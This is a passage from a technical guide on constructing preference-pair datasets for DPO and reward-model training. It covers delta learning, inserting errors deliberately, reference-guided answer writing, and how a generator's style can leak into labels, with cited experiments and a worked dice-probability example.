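Each change added about one point. Both left the judge and the strong generators unchanged, so the ablation supports the developers' diagnosis. It doesn't show that the new generators were needed, because the developers didn't apply the same two changes to the older pool.

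Combining both kinds of pair beat using only the large-over-small pairs by an average of 2.8 points, but about two thirds of that gain came from one benchmark. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

The worst of a handful of answers is a much less extreme choice than the worst of 200, so taking it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Xiao and colleagues. A very weak model could still make the worst answer's quality too low.

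### Delta learning

The large-over-small pairs in the table need no judge, because the builder assumes the larger model's answer is better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) developed this method and tested how weak both models can be.

In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters wrote all the chosen answers to the 271,000 prompts behind Tülu 3, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote all the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the average score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 data, with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings, raised it to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter model itself averaged 57.5, only 0.3 points above Tülu-3-8B-SFT before DPO.

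A model can't gain much by imitating answers no better than its own. In a pilot experiment, Geng and colleagues removed stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the remaining chosen answers. Its average score fell from 63.9 to 56.1. When they instead trained the original model with DPO on the same chosen answers paired with the rejected ones, its average rose to 64.5. DPO teaches the model how the better answer differs from the worse one, and the model can apply that difference to produce answers better than either.

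Geng and colleagues showed this in a toy experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But using DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings changed almost nothing. The experiment is also a warning, because DPO extrapolated a difference in style as readily as it would a difference in quality.

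Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its strength is the cosine α of the angle between that direction and the perfect one. Its error rate is arccos(α)/π. For example, a student with α = 0.8 is wrong 20 percent of the time, and two teachers with α = 0.6 and 0.4 are wrong 30 and 37 percent of the time. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one, along the difference of their directions. This difference points partly toward the perfect direction whenever one teacher is stronger than the other, however weak both are.

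For a student of strength α₀ and teachers of strength α_c and α_r, the useful part of the step is proportional to

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²).

The useful part of the difference between the two teachers grows with the gap between them and shrinks as the student improves. The rest of the difference is error. In a space with many dimensions, errors in random directions are nearly perpendicular to the student's own errors, so they do little damage at first, but a student that trains too long picks them up. The proof covers most pairs of teachers, but the errors of two language models from one family are hardly random. The theorem therefore explains how the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

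Model size is a decent substitute for a judge when labelling preference pairs. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5 percent of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences, the average score was 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 they obtained without a judge. So the roughly one-fifth of labels that did not match GPT-4o's preferences did no measurable harm overall.

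The choice of the two models matters more. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered little once they were about as good as the trained model's own. Training made the model worse in two pairings, where the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32-billion or 14-billion model. Both answers in these pairs were much better than anything the trained model wrote, and DPO made both less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect the model was unlearning good behavior. A builder who uses this method should therefore choose rejected answers that are worse than the chosen ones and also bad compared with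 what the model being trained writes.

A weakness of delta learning is that one model writes all the chosen answers, so that model's habits predict the label. For example, Olmo 3's developers found that their larger model wrote longer answers, and they had to control for length.

### Gaps between generators and gaps within pairs

The quality gap between two generators is an average, and individual pairs can differ widely from it. Both models may answer an easy prompt correctly, and occasionally the smaller model gives the better response. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the difference in ability between the models the generator-level delta and the difference in quality within one pair the sample-level delta. They studied both by training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on math problems with long written reasoning.

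To vary the generator-level gap, they generated every rejected answer with the same 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen answers with progressively stronger models. A judge rated how well each reasoning step followed from the one before. The average gap in this rating grew from 0.96 points when the stronger model had 7 billion parameters to 2.08 when it had 49 billion. Results on math hardly changed, but results on science questions and code, which were not in the training data, improved steadily.

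To study the sample-level gap, they fixed one pairing of models and selected the pairs with the widest differences. Training on the top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500. On hard math problems, the full set led to 60 percent accuracy, and the selections came within 0.65 points of that. So a builder who has already generated the answers can judge them and train on about two thirds fewer pairs, although the judging takes extra work.

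One of their results doesn't fit well with the idea of a quality gap. They built pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong final answers, and every combination improved math accuracy, from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0. Preferring right answers to wrong ones helped most, but even the reverse helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning and less from the final answer. That doesn't fully explain why reversed pairs would help, unless the reasoning in wrong answers was often better. Some of the gain may be unrelated to the labels. When Geng and colleagues reversed their own pairs for general chat, the model got worse, so the benefit from reversed pairs may be specific to math reasoning or to this test's small set of 3,500 problems.

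### Deliberately worse answers

A builder can also have a capable model write a bad answer on purpose. In RLCD, a method from 2023, one model answers each prompt twice, once when told to show a good quality and once when told to show its opposite. The instructions determine which answer is labeled better, so no judge is needed. Pace and colleagues added either RLCD pairs or their own best-worst pairs to the same human comparisons, and the best-worst pairs gave larger gains. They point out that RLCD's labels are noisy and that its answers don't resemble what the policy itself would write.

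A more precise approach is to insert an error into a good answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's developers did this for the image-understanding version of Llama 3. They had a language model add "subtle but meaningful errors" to good answers, such as a different object, a wrong attribute or a calculation mistake. They also used the model's own discarded samples as rejected answers.

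Inserting errors into good answers could address both problems with preference data. An editor could turn the plain right answer to the train question into the plain wrong one, which opens a wide gap in quality without changing the style. But *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reward models for images and text, cites earlier work and argues that such data generalize poorly, because reward models learn the patterns that separate edited answers from originals.

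A longer answer to the train question shows how this could happen. Suppose the original reads, "From 14:40 to 15:40 is one hour, and from there to 16:05 is 25 minutes, so the trip takes 1 hour 25 minutes." An editor that changes only the last number leaves an answer that contradicts its own working, and a reward model can learn to detect the contradiction without checking any arithmetic. A model that makes a real mistake tends to carry it through. It might count 35 minutes in the second step and add correctly from there, so its answer would contain no contradiction to detect.

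Zhang and colleagues use one model to write all the candidates for each prompt, and no second model edits them. If the candidates all score high, the builders add noise to the input image and have the same model answer again. The model then makes mistakes because the image is unclear, but still writes in its usual style. For questions about a document, a builder could similarly hide a passage. These changes produce errors from missing or misread information, so they wouldn't help with a question like the one about the train, where everything the model needs fits in one line.

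### How wide the gap should be

The main argument for wide gaps is that they make the labels more reliable. Suppose two answers really differ by 0.55 points on a five-point scale and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the judge scores each answer once, the better answer gets the higher score 78 percent of the time. This rises to 92 percent for a difference of one point and more than 99 percent for two points.

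Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found a similar pattern in human comparisons. They measured the gap within each of 512 pairs with a reward model and had GPT-4 judge each pair twelve times. In the fifth of pairs with the widest gap, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times for more than half and agreed with the original label for 83 percent. In the fifth with the narrowest gap, it gave the same verdict every time for fewer than 40 percent. Reward models trained only on pairs with a wide gap led to better policies, even though this left less data.

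Their mathematical argument is weaker. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chosen answer would win only with some probability p, but training treats it as the certain winner. Lin and colleagues calculate the mean squared error that this causes in the loss and conclude that it is smallest when p is high and similar for all pairs. They multiply the average of (1 − p)² by the average squared score difference, as if the two were independent, but p is a function of the score difference. Without the independence assumption, the error for a pair with difference d is d/(1 + e^d), which is 0 for an exact tie, 0.27 at d = 1 and 0.14 at d = 3. This supports choosing wide gaps over moderate ones, but not dropping near ties. Near ties should be dropped because their labels are noisy or reflect the judge's taste.

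Pairs with a very wide quality gap soon contribute almost no gradient, because the loss flattens once the reward model ranks them confidently. Zhang and colleagues criticize datasets in which nearly all preferences are strong, since training on them takes a lot of data and tends to overfit. A reward model also has to be accurate on the answers it will score. Late in reinforcement learning, the policy's answers to a prompt may all be decent, and a reward model trained only on pairs of good and terrible answers has had little training in telling decent ones apart.

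Near ties can be useful if their labels are good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that dropping the human comparisons with the least certain labels made its reward model worse. Pace and colleagues found that dropping the least certain comparisons helped when the labels were machine-made. To explain the difference, they suggest that they had enough synthetic pairs to discard some, and that human labels on close calls may still carry information that a preference model's predictions don't.

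Much of the disagreement goes away once the width of the gap is separated from the reliability of the label. A unit test can label two programs with near certainty even when they differ by one character. With an imperfect judge, averaging four scores per answer raises the accuracy on the 0.55-point gap from 78 to 94 percent, as long as the errors are random. It seems sensible to build most of a dataset from gaps that the judge can detect reliably and to add narrower ones where a checker or repeated judging can support the label. The experiments described here don't show what proportion is best. The levelling off at 0.55 points in Geng and colleagues' work is an average over whole datasets and doesn't translate into a minimum for each pair.

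### Choosing a repair for an all-good set

The right repair depends on why all the answers are good, which the pilot batch can partly reveal.

| What the builder finds | Repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated judging shows a stable difference | Keep the set and average several scores per answer | The difference may be one of style |
| The same generator sometimes fails on the prompt | Draw more samples until one is clearly worse | High cost if failures are rare |
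| The generator hardly ever fails, but smaller models do | Add an answer from a weaker model | The weak model's style marks the rejected answer |
| The answer depends on an image or document | Have the same generator answer from a degraded input | Covers only errors of missing or misread information |
| An important kind of error never turns up | Insert it into a good answer, in a small share of pairs | The reward model learns the traces of editing |
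| Weaker models also answer well | Leave the prompt out | The dataset loses its easiest prompts |

The judge should score each new answer together with the others, without knowing where it came from. A weaker model still answers many easy prompts correctly, and an inserted error sometimes doesn't matter. If the new answer scores as high as the rest, the set is still uniform and the builder should not label that answer as rejected. If every answer in the set is bad, these repairs can only pair a bad answer with a worse one. Wrong-over-wrong pairs gave the smallest gain on math of the four combinations that Lee and colleagues tested, so such a set usually needs a better answer.

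## Writing a better answer from a reference when every candidate is weak

Some prompts are so hard for a generator that every answer it writes is bad. If it has a 2 percent chance of answering well, sixteen samples contain no good answer 72 percent of the time, and the builder needs 149 samples for a 95 percent chance of at least one. The generator can often do much better if it first sees a reference, such as a trusted answer, solution or source text. It then only has to explain or rewrite a solution, which is easier than finding one.

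### Why more samples don't fix the set

Even if a good answer turns up, the judge has to recognize it. Suppose the judge passes every good answer and wrongly passes 5 percent of the bad ones. On a prompt with a 2 percent success rate, 6.9 percent of all answers pass, and only 29 percent of those are good. Drawing more samples doesn't change that share.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) faced a version of this problem in *STaR*, where they trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on its own written reasoning. They tried to cover more problems by sampling more answers at a higher temperature. The model then reached the right answer through wrong reasoning more often, and models trained on this reasoning did worse than those trained only on low-temperature answers.

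Many builders leave out prompts whose candidates are all weak. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a dataset in which two small models answer each question several times and a program checks the answers. Each pair needs one right answer and one wrong answer, so questions with only wrong answers produce no pairs.

Losing them matters because a reward model needs to be most accurate on the best answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this for a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model gives the same spread of scores but may rank the answers wrongly. Training then weights an answer with score u in proportion to e^(u/β). When β is 0.1, an answer at the top of the range gets about 148 times the weight of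 one in the middle. If the reward model puts a mediocre answer at the top, the policy moves strongly toward it. But the starting model rarely writes good answers, so its samples give the reward model few examples to learn from.

### Showing the generator the answer first

Zelikman and colleagues introduced a technique called rationalization. Their model first reasoned through each question and gave an answer. If the answer was wrong, they gave the model the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They kept the reasoning only if it ended in the right answer. They then removed the hint from the prompt, trained the original model on the result, and repeated the process with the improved model.

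Bayes' rule shows why the hint can help so much. Write x for the question, y for the right answer and r for a piece of reasoning. Then

P(r | x, y) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r) / P(y | x).

If the model reaches the right answer y 2 percent of the time, P(y | x) is 0.02, and conditioning on y makes any reasoning that is certain to lead to it 50 times more probable. A model with a hint in its prompt only approximates this formula. The formula also raises the probability of unsound reasoning that ends in the right answer.

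Rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, it raised accuracy only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, and that run also had ten more rounds of training. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the generator could rarely work out how to reach the reference answer in GSM8K, even with a hint. Reasoning written with a hint covered only 0.5 percent of the training questions there, compared with 8.5 percent in CommonsenseQA.

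Zelikman and colleagues trained the model to imitate the good reasoning and made no preference pairs. The hint is used only after the model has failed, so anyone who wants pairs already has the failed answers to use as the rejected ones.

### Kinds of reference

References differ in how much of the work they do for the writer, and each kind tends to leave its own traces.

| Reference | What the writer still has to supply | Likely trace in the answer |
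|---|---|---|
| Verified final result | All of the reasoning | A conclusion without support |
| Worked solution or expert answer | An explanation for this reader | Copied phrases |
| Source document | The relevant facts and their connection | Mentions of "the passage" |
| Rubric, a list of grading criteria | Any facts the criteria don't contain | Headings that follow the criteria |
| Critique based on a similar prompt | All of the facts | Advice that doesn't fit the question |

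*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a simple prompt that gives the generator a task, a rubric and a target score, so the same prompt can produce strong, middling and weak answers. If the generator doesn't know the answer, a general rubric that lists only accuracy and clarity won't supply it, but a specific one can provide the hard part, as when a medical rubric names the correct diagnosis.

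A critique can also come from a good answer to a different prompt. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (Mehri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen prompts and answers. For each pair, GPT-4o mini wrote one description of what made the prompt good and another of what made the answer good. It used the first description to write new, related prompts. It then drafted an answer to each new prompt and revised the draft using the parts of the second description that applied.

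They compared this with the usual method of having the model write a separate critique of every draft. Both methods produced 10,000 examples, which they used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by imitation. On AlpacaEval 2, the critiques from reference answers led to a corrected win rate of 44.0 percent, against 42.9 for separate critiques, a difference within the margin of error. On Arena-Hard, another test in which a model judges the answers, the gap was wider, at 35.9 percent against 30.8. The reference-based method also needs only one critique per reference answer, which it reuses for many new prompts.

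When every candidate is weak, critiques of this kind are most useful if the answers are vague, incomplete or badly organized, but they can't supply a missing fact. Mehri and colleagues used only the revised answers, but each draft and its revision could also form a preference pair if a judge confirmed that the revision was better.

The reference can also go to the judge instead of the writer. In *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model being trained wrote five answers to each prompt, and a judge with access to tools such as web search picked the best and the worst. If a second model rated the pair too low, the system rewrote the prompts for both the writer and the judge and tried again. All the answers come from the model being trained, so no other model's style enters the data. But better evidence improves only the ranking, so if all five answers are wrong, the judge has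 no right answer to choose. Rewriting the prompt then helps only if the model could have answered correctly with better instructions.

### The procedure

A builder who has a reference for each prompt can repair an all-bad set in seven steps.

1. Confirm that every candidate is bad. This takes an answer key, a test or a pass mark written down in advance, because low scores from a judge may only mean that the judge is strict.
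2. Obtain the reference and check it independently. Disagreement between the candidates and the reference may be the reference's fault.
3. Decide what the generator sees. For a fresh answer, it sees the prompt and the reference. For a revision, it also sees the best weak candidate and a critique of it.
4. Ask for a complete answer that makes sense to a reader who has only the prompt. The instructions should forbid any mention of the reference and should set a length close to that of the weak candidates.
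5. Compare the new answer with the reference. The facts and the result should agree, each step should support the next, and the wording should be the writer's own.
6. Mix the new answer with the weak ones in random order and have the judge score them all without knowing who wrote which. The judge may need to know the correct result, but it shouldn't see the reference's wording.
7. Keep the new answer only if it meets the pass mark and clearly beats the best weak candidate. Otherwise, allow one or two more attempts and then drop the prompt.

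*Cooper* (2025) uses a length instruction like the one in the fourth step, but to produce a worse answer instead of a better one. It shows a language model a math problem with a correct solution and prompts it to write a misleading wrong solution of similar length. Without such an instruction, a writer that has just seen a full solution will usually write more than the generators that failed.

The seventh step needs a margin because a new answer that is no better than the four old ones still has a one-in-five chance of scoring highest. The noise threshold from the pilot batch works here too, with a factor of 3.86 for five answers. If the judge's noise is 0.5 and it scores each answer four times, a lead of one point is enough.

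The limit on attempts also matters, because a judge that wrongly passes 5 percent of bad answers has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten bad drafts.

### A worked example

The prompt, answers and scores below are invented. The prompt is "Two fair dice are rolled, and at least one of them shows a six. What is the probability that both do?" A small generator writes four answers, and a judge scores each one four times from 1 to 5.

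| Weak candidate | Average score |
|---|---|
| One die already shows a six, so only the other die matters. It has six equally likely faces, and just one of them is a six. The dice don't affect each other, so the probability is 1/6. | 2 |
| The chance of a six is 1/6 for each die, so the chance of two sixes is 1/36. | 1.75 |
| At least one die is a six, so the answer is 1/6. | 1.5 |
| There are two dice and one six is given, so the probability is 1/2. | 1.25 |

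The answer key gives 1/11, so all four candidates are wrong. The builder finds a short textbook solution, "Reduced sample space: 11 outcomes. P = 1/11", and confirms it by listing the possible rolls. The generator receives the question and this solution and writes a first draft: "According to the solution, the reduced sample space has 11 outcomes, so the answer is 1/11."

This draft has the right result but fails the fifth step. It mentions a solution that the reader can't see, borrows a phrase from it, and doesn't explain where the 11 outcomes come from. The second draft is better:

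"The dice can land in 36 equally likely ways. In 25 of them neither shows a six, which leaves 11 with at least one. Only one of those 11 is a double six, so the probability is 1/11."

The judge scores it again alongside the four weak answers, in a new random order, and gives it 4.75. Its lead of 2.75 points is far above the required margin, so it becomes the chosen answer.

The builder uses the first candidate as the rejected answer. It has 37 words and the new answer has 38, and both explain the reasoning in three plain sentences. The main difference is that the new answer counts the possible rolls correctly. The lowest-scoring candidate has only 14 words, so pairing it with the new answer would have made length a clue to the label.

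### Using the reference itself as the chosen answer

If the reference is already a complete answer, the builder could pair it directly with one of the model's own answers instead of writing a new one. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, show how this can go wrong. They trained a model on texts containing new facts, then wrote questions about those facts and made DPO pairs that always used the reference as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

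The pairs included questions that the model had already answered correctly. On AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, 85 percent of the rejected answers were correct. The two answers in those pairs differed only in style, and DPO taught the model to avoid its own correct answers. Its accuracy fell from 88.5 to 73.8 percent.

Removing such pairs prevents the damage but may not improve the model. In a second experiment, with questions about long stories, about two thirds of the rejected answers were correct. Training on all pairs lowered accuracy from 56.2 percent to at most 52.8 percent. When Yamamoto and Kawahara removed the pairs in which both answers were correct, accuracy was 56.5 percent, not clearly better than before DPO. The answers in the remaining pairs differed factually, but the chosen answer still always had the reference's style.

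Their solution is to keep the pairs that differ only in style and reverse their labels. Let p be the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is wrong. If the style difference is the same in every pair, then the ordinary pairs pull the model toward the reference's style with a total strength proportional to p. The reversed pairs pull it away with strength w(1 − p), where w is their weight. The two cancel when

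w = p / (1 − p).

For AToKE, p is 0.148 and w is about 0.17. With this weighting, accuracy rose to 98.2 percent, and in the story experiment it reached 59.2 percent. The proof covers only the start of training, and the assumption of a constant style difference is plausible only because one template produced all the chosen answers and one model wrote all the rejected ones. Both experiments also taught the model facts it had largely stored already, which is easier than answering a prompt where every sample fails.

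The results support the first and sixth steps of the procedure. A builder who assumes without checking that the reference is better than the model's answer may end up with a dataset that mostly captures differences in style.

### Revising a weak answer

A revision keeps most of a weak answer and changes what is wrong with it. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses revision to make training data for reward models. A language model writes one answer, and the method sets in advance whether the second should be better or worse. The model is then given that label and a list of qualities such as accuracy, relevance and completeness, and edits its first answer to match the label. An optional check removes pairs in which the edit seems to have failed.

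They added these pairs to human comparisons and trained four reward models on each of three datasets. The method produced the most accurate reward model in eleven of the twelve cases and tied for first in the other, against competitors that included Pace and colleagues' best-against-worst sampling. The margins were often small, and most of the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used only 256 pairs. If so, each figure has a margin of error of roughly four to six points, and the consistent ranking is better evidence than any single result.

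When Shen and colleagues dropped the list of qualities and asked only for a "good" or "bad" answer, the accuracy of their smallest Gemini reward model on a question-answering dataset fell from 68.0 to 63.7 percent, the same as with human data alone. Skipping the final check lowered accuracy by about one point or less. The method used about 30 percent more tokens than RLCD, which writes the two answers independently.

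The edited answer in RMBoost can be either the winner or the loser, so signs of editing don't necessarily reveal the label. A dataset builder who revises answers only when every candidate is bad loses this protection, because the edited answer then always wins.

RMBoost doesn't normally use an outside reference, but Shen and colleagues also tested a version that does. The winners were answers from each dataset's fine-tuning examples, such as human-written summaries or highly rated model answers, and the model wrote a worse answer from each one. Accuracy rose by 0.8 and 2.0 points on two datasets and fell by 0.8 on the third. With this method, the loser is deliberately made worse, not just assumed to be worse, but it may not contain the mistakes that the policy makes.

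### Revision compared with a fresh answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison between revising an answer and writing a new one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo then improved each answer with as few changes as possible, a method called CLAIR. GPT-4 Turbo also answered the same prompts without seeing Llama's answers. In both datasets, the chosen answer came from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Llama.

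In a third dataset, Llama wrote both answers and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one. The table shows how much Llama improved on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

| | Revised answer | Fresh answer | Better of two Llama answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens shared by the two answers | 43% | 24% | 39% |
| Change after DPO, in points | +0.55 | −5.00 | +4.00 |
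| Change after APO-zero | +7.65 | −1.70 | +4.65 |
| Change after imitating the chosen answer | +0.65 | +2.45 | +0.65 |

Training Llama to prefer fresh answers from the stronger model made it worse under both preference methods, although training it to imitate the same answers helped. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that preference training picks up any difference between the two answers. Most of the differences in a revision are improvements, but a fresh answer also differs in content, structure, tone and length in many ways that have nothing to do with quality.

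The revisions worked much better with APO-zero than with DPO. DPO depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can reduce the loss by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. APO-zero uses the loss

−σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected)),

where r is the same implicit reward as in DPO. This loss explicitly raises the probability of the chosen answer. That suits reference-guided answers, which should be better than anything the policy would normally write. With DPO, pairs of Llama's own answers did better than revisions on this test and about equally well on a second version of it, where the gains were 5.20 and 5.05 points.

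Even a careful revision brings in some of the editor's style. In one example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the question is how many restaurants in a table are in Paris. The revision correctly changes "2 out of 5" to 3, but it also adds a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital. After DPO on the revisions, Llama's answers were on average 966 characters longer. In both datasets, one model wrote every chosen answer, a weakness they share with delta learning.

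The choice between editing a weak answer and writing a fresh one also depends on where the mistake is. If a solution has the right method and a slip near the end, an editor can fix the slip and everything after it. The best weak answer to the dice question goes wrong in its first sentence, where it treats "at least one" as if a particular die had shown a six, so nothing after that is worth keeping. An editor told to change as little as possible might replace only the final 1/6 with 1/11, which would leave the same kind of telltale contradiction as an inserted error. A fresh answer is safer here, with its length and format matched to the rejected one.

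### References and several generators

The builder can reduce any one model's influence by having several models write the reference-guided answers. Some recent systems do part of this. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used five open models to answer Chinese legal questions, partly to keep one model's style from becoming a cue, but the models wrote without a reference. The builders discarded any question whose five answers all got the same score.

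In their work on rubrics, Zhang and colleagues instead used several strong models to improve the reference. They warn that a reward model trained directly on stronger models' answers may learn superficial features. So they had GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers to a prompt, identify how they differed, and add those points to the prompt's rubric. A smaller model then used the rubric to grade the policy's own answers during reinforcement learning, and the policy was never trained on the strong answers.

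They measured how often the trained policy beat Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

| Basis for the rubric | General prompts | Medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One pair of strong answers | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs of strong answers | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs from a more varied set of models | 39.7% | 34.4% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing strong answers. Using a more varied set of models added one point to the win rate on general prompts, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 test prompts, and three points on medical prompts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so these win rates may partly reflect its biases. But the policy's score also rose on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most varied set of models.

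This approach mostly avoids the problem of borrowed style, but it needs a policy that can already write answers of different quality. If every answer fails the same criteria, they all get the same rubric score.

### How reference-guided answers fail

Wrong references are concentrated in the sets where every candidate looks bad. Suppose 2 percent of the references for 1,000 prompts are wrong, and the generator really fails on 5 percent of the other prompts. Those failures produce 49 all-bad sets. The candidates for the 20 prompts with wrong references will usually look all bad too, because correct answers don't match the reference. About 29 percent of the sets flagged as all bad then have a wrong reference.

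A typical sign of a wrong reference is that the candidates agree with each other but not with it. Candidates can also agree on a wrong answer, as two of the four dice answers do with 1/6, so someone who hasn't seen the reference should solve the problem again before anyone overrules it. If the reference is wrong and nobody catches it, the generator will write a persuasive argument for a false result, and the pair will teach the reward model to prefer that argument to a correct answer.

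Zelikman and colleagues show several correct answers whose reasoning doesn't support them. In one, the model restates that the answer must be a place to gain knowledge, then answers "a meeting" without giving a reason. Another question asks where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model's reasoning favors the airport, but it concludes with the correct answer, a train station. The model had seen hints during training and had apparently learned that the hinted option was always right.

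To test whether an answer's reasoning supports its conclusion, the builder can remove the conclusion and ask another model, which hasn't seen the reference, to finish the answer from the reasoning alone. If that model usually reaches a different result, the reasoning doesn't support the conclusion. Checking only the final result would miss this problem. It matters for preference data because, as Lee and colleagues found, a model trained on math pairs may learn more from the reasoning than from the final answer.

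An answer written from a reference can copy its wording or mention material the reader hasn't seen. A search for phrases such as "the provided solution" finds the obvious cases. Others are harder to spot, such as a mention of "equation 3" in an answer that has no numbered equations. A reader who has seen the prompt but not the reference can help by marking everything in the answer that doesn't make sense.

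To check for copied wording, the builder can use Yamamoto and Kawahara's measure, the share of an answer's words that lie in runs of three or more words also found in the source document. Some overlap is unavoidable because names and technical terms have to match, so it helps to compare the chosen answers with the weak candidates, whose writers never saw the reference. If the share is much higher in the chosen answers, the wording probably came from the reference. When all the references come from one textbook or website, such copying makes that source's phrasing a sign of the better answer.

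**Unfamiliar methods.** An expert solution may use methods that the policy hasn't learned. The policy then gives the solution a much lower average probability per token than it gives its own answers. An unfamiliar style also lowers this average, so a low value alone doesn't prove that the methods are new to the policy.

An answer written from a reference will unavoidably be some distance from what the policy would write on its own. Shen and colleagues describe this distance as the ratio between an answer's probability under the special instructions and its probability in ordinary use, and for normal data they want the ratio close to 1. When every candidate is bad, the ratio has to be large. If a reference raises the chance of a good answer from 2 percent to nearly 100 percent, good answers become about 50 times more common than in the policy's own samples. The builder can only keep differences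 in style from adding to this distance.

The policy can write the reference-guided answer itself, as in STaR. The chosen and rejected answers then have the same writer, and a policy that can explain a solution when it sees one can probably learn from that explanation. If it can't explain the solution, a stronger writer can produce the answer instead. A reward model can still benefit from such answers, since it only has to recognize them. Training the policy on them is riskier, especially when they contain facts it never learned. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite earlier work in which teaching a model new facts made it hallucinate more.

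A judge that sees the full reference may score an answer by how closely it follows the text. Yamamoto and Kawahara's scoring method for the story questions shows how this can happen. To mark down vague answers, they multiply the judge's score for the model's answer by the ratio of that answer's word overlap with the source to the reference answer's overlap. Suppose a correct answer in the model's own words gets 0.9 from the judge but has half as much overlap as the reference answer. Its final score of 0.45 falls below their threshold of 0.5, so it counts as wrong.

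The builder can test for this by scoring correct answers that use a different method. For the dice question, one such answer is "The chance of two sixes is 1/36 and the chance of at least one is 11/36. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/11." This answer should score about as high as the one that counts the rolls. If it scores much lower, the judge is rewarding the method or wording of the reference.

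If the reference is hidden entirely, a judge that can't solve the dice question may choose the confident answer of 1/6. Cai and colleagues had their judge score the content of legal answers without a reference, so it couldn't reward answers for resembling one, but it had to rely on its own knowledge of the law. For prompts that every generator failed, the judge should at least be given the verified result.

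### Prompts without a reference

If no reliable reference exists, the builder may still be able to use a weak answer by changing the prompt. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) observes that a rejected answer is often a good answer to a slightly different request. It keeps the original preference pair, writes a new prompt that the rejected answer satisfies, and adds the same two answers under that prompt with the labels reversed.

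The best weak answer to the dice question, 1/6, would be correct if the prompt were "Two fair dice are rolled, and the first one shows a six. What is the probability that both do?", and 1/11 would be wrong. With both pairs in the dataset, each answer is preferred once and rejected once, so a reward model can't fit the labels by learning which answer has the better style. It has to distinguish "at least one" from "the first one".

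Changing the prompt can also provide a pair when no good answer to the original is available. Under the new prompt, the builder can choose the existing answer 1/6 over the existing answer 1/36. Someone still has to verify that the new prompt makes one answer right and the other wrong. The method suits answers that solve a similar problem or break a stated constraint, such as a word limit. It doesn't suit the candidate that answered 1/2, because its reasoning wouldn't be a good reply to any obvious question.

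## How a generator's style comes to predict the label

Suppose one strong model writes the new answer for every all-bad set in a dataset. Each new answer is better than the weak candidates, so the judge correctly prefers it. But if that model often uses headings and ends with a summary, those features will appear mostly in chosen answers. Similarly, if a weak model writes an extra answer for every all-good set, its style will appear mostly in rejected answers. In both cases, a reward model can fit the labels by learning to recognize the added model's style, which may be easier than learning to recognize a good answer.

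### Shared style and one-sided style

A complaint that the answers in a dataset "all sound the same" can refer to two problems. If one model wrote every answer, the chosen and rejected answers share a style. The other problem arises when one model wrote the chosen answers and another wrote the rejected ones, because answers then sound alike within each group but differ between groups, so style predicts the label.

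Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a quality part and a style part. If both answers in a pair share a style, their style parts are equal and cancel in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the model can't learn from that pair either to use style as a shortcut or to ignore it. For example, if every answer to the train question opens with "Great question!", training never compares a chatty wrong answer with a plain right one. When the model later scores answers in both styles, the style part of each score is largely an accidental result of its earlier training.

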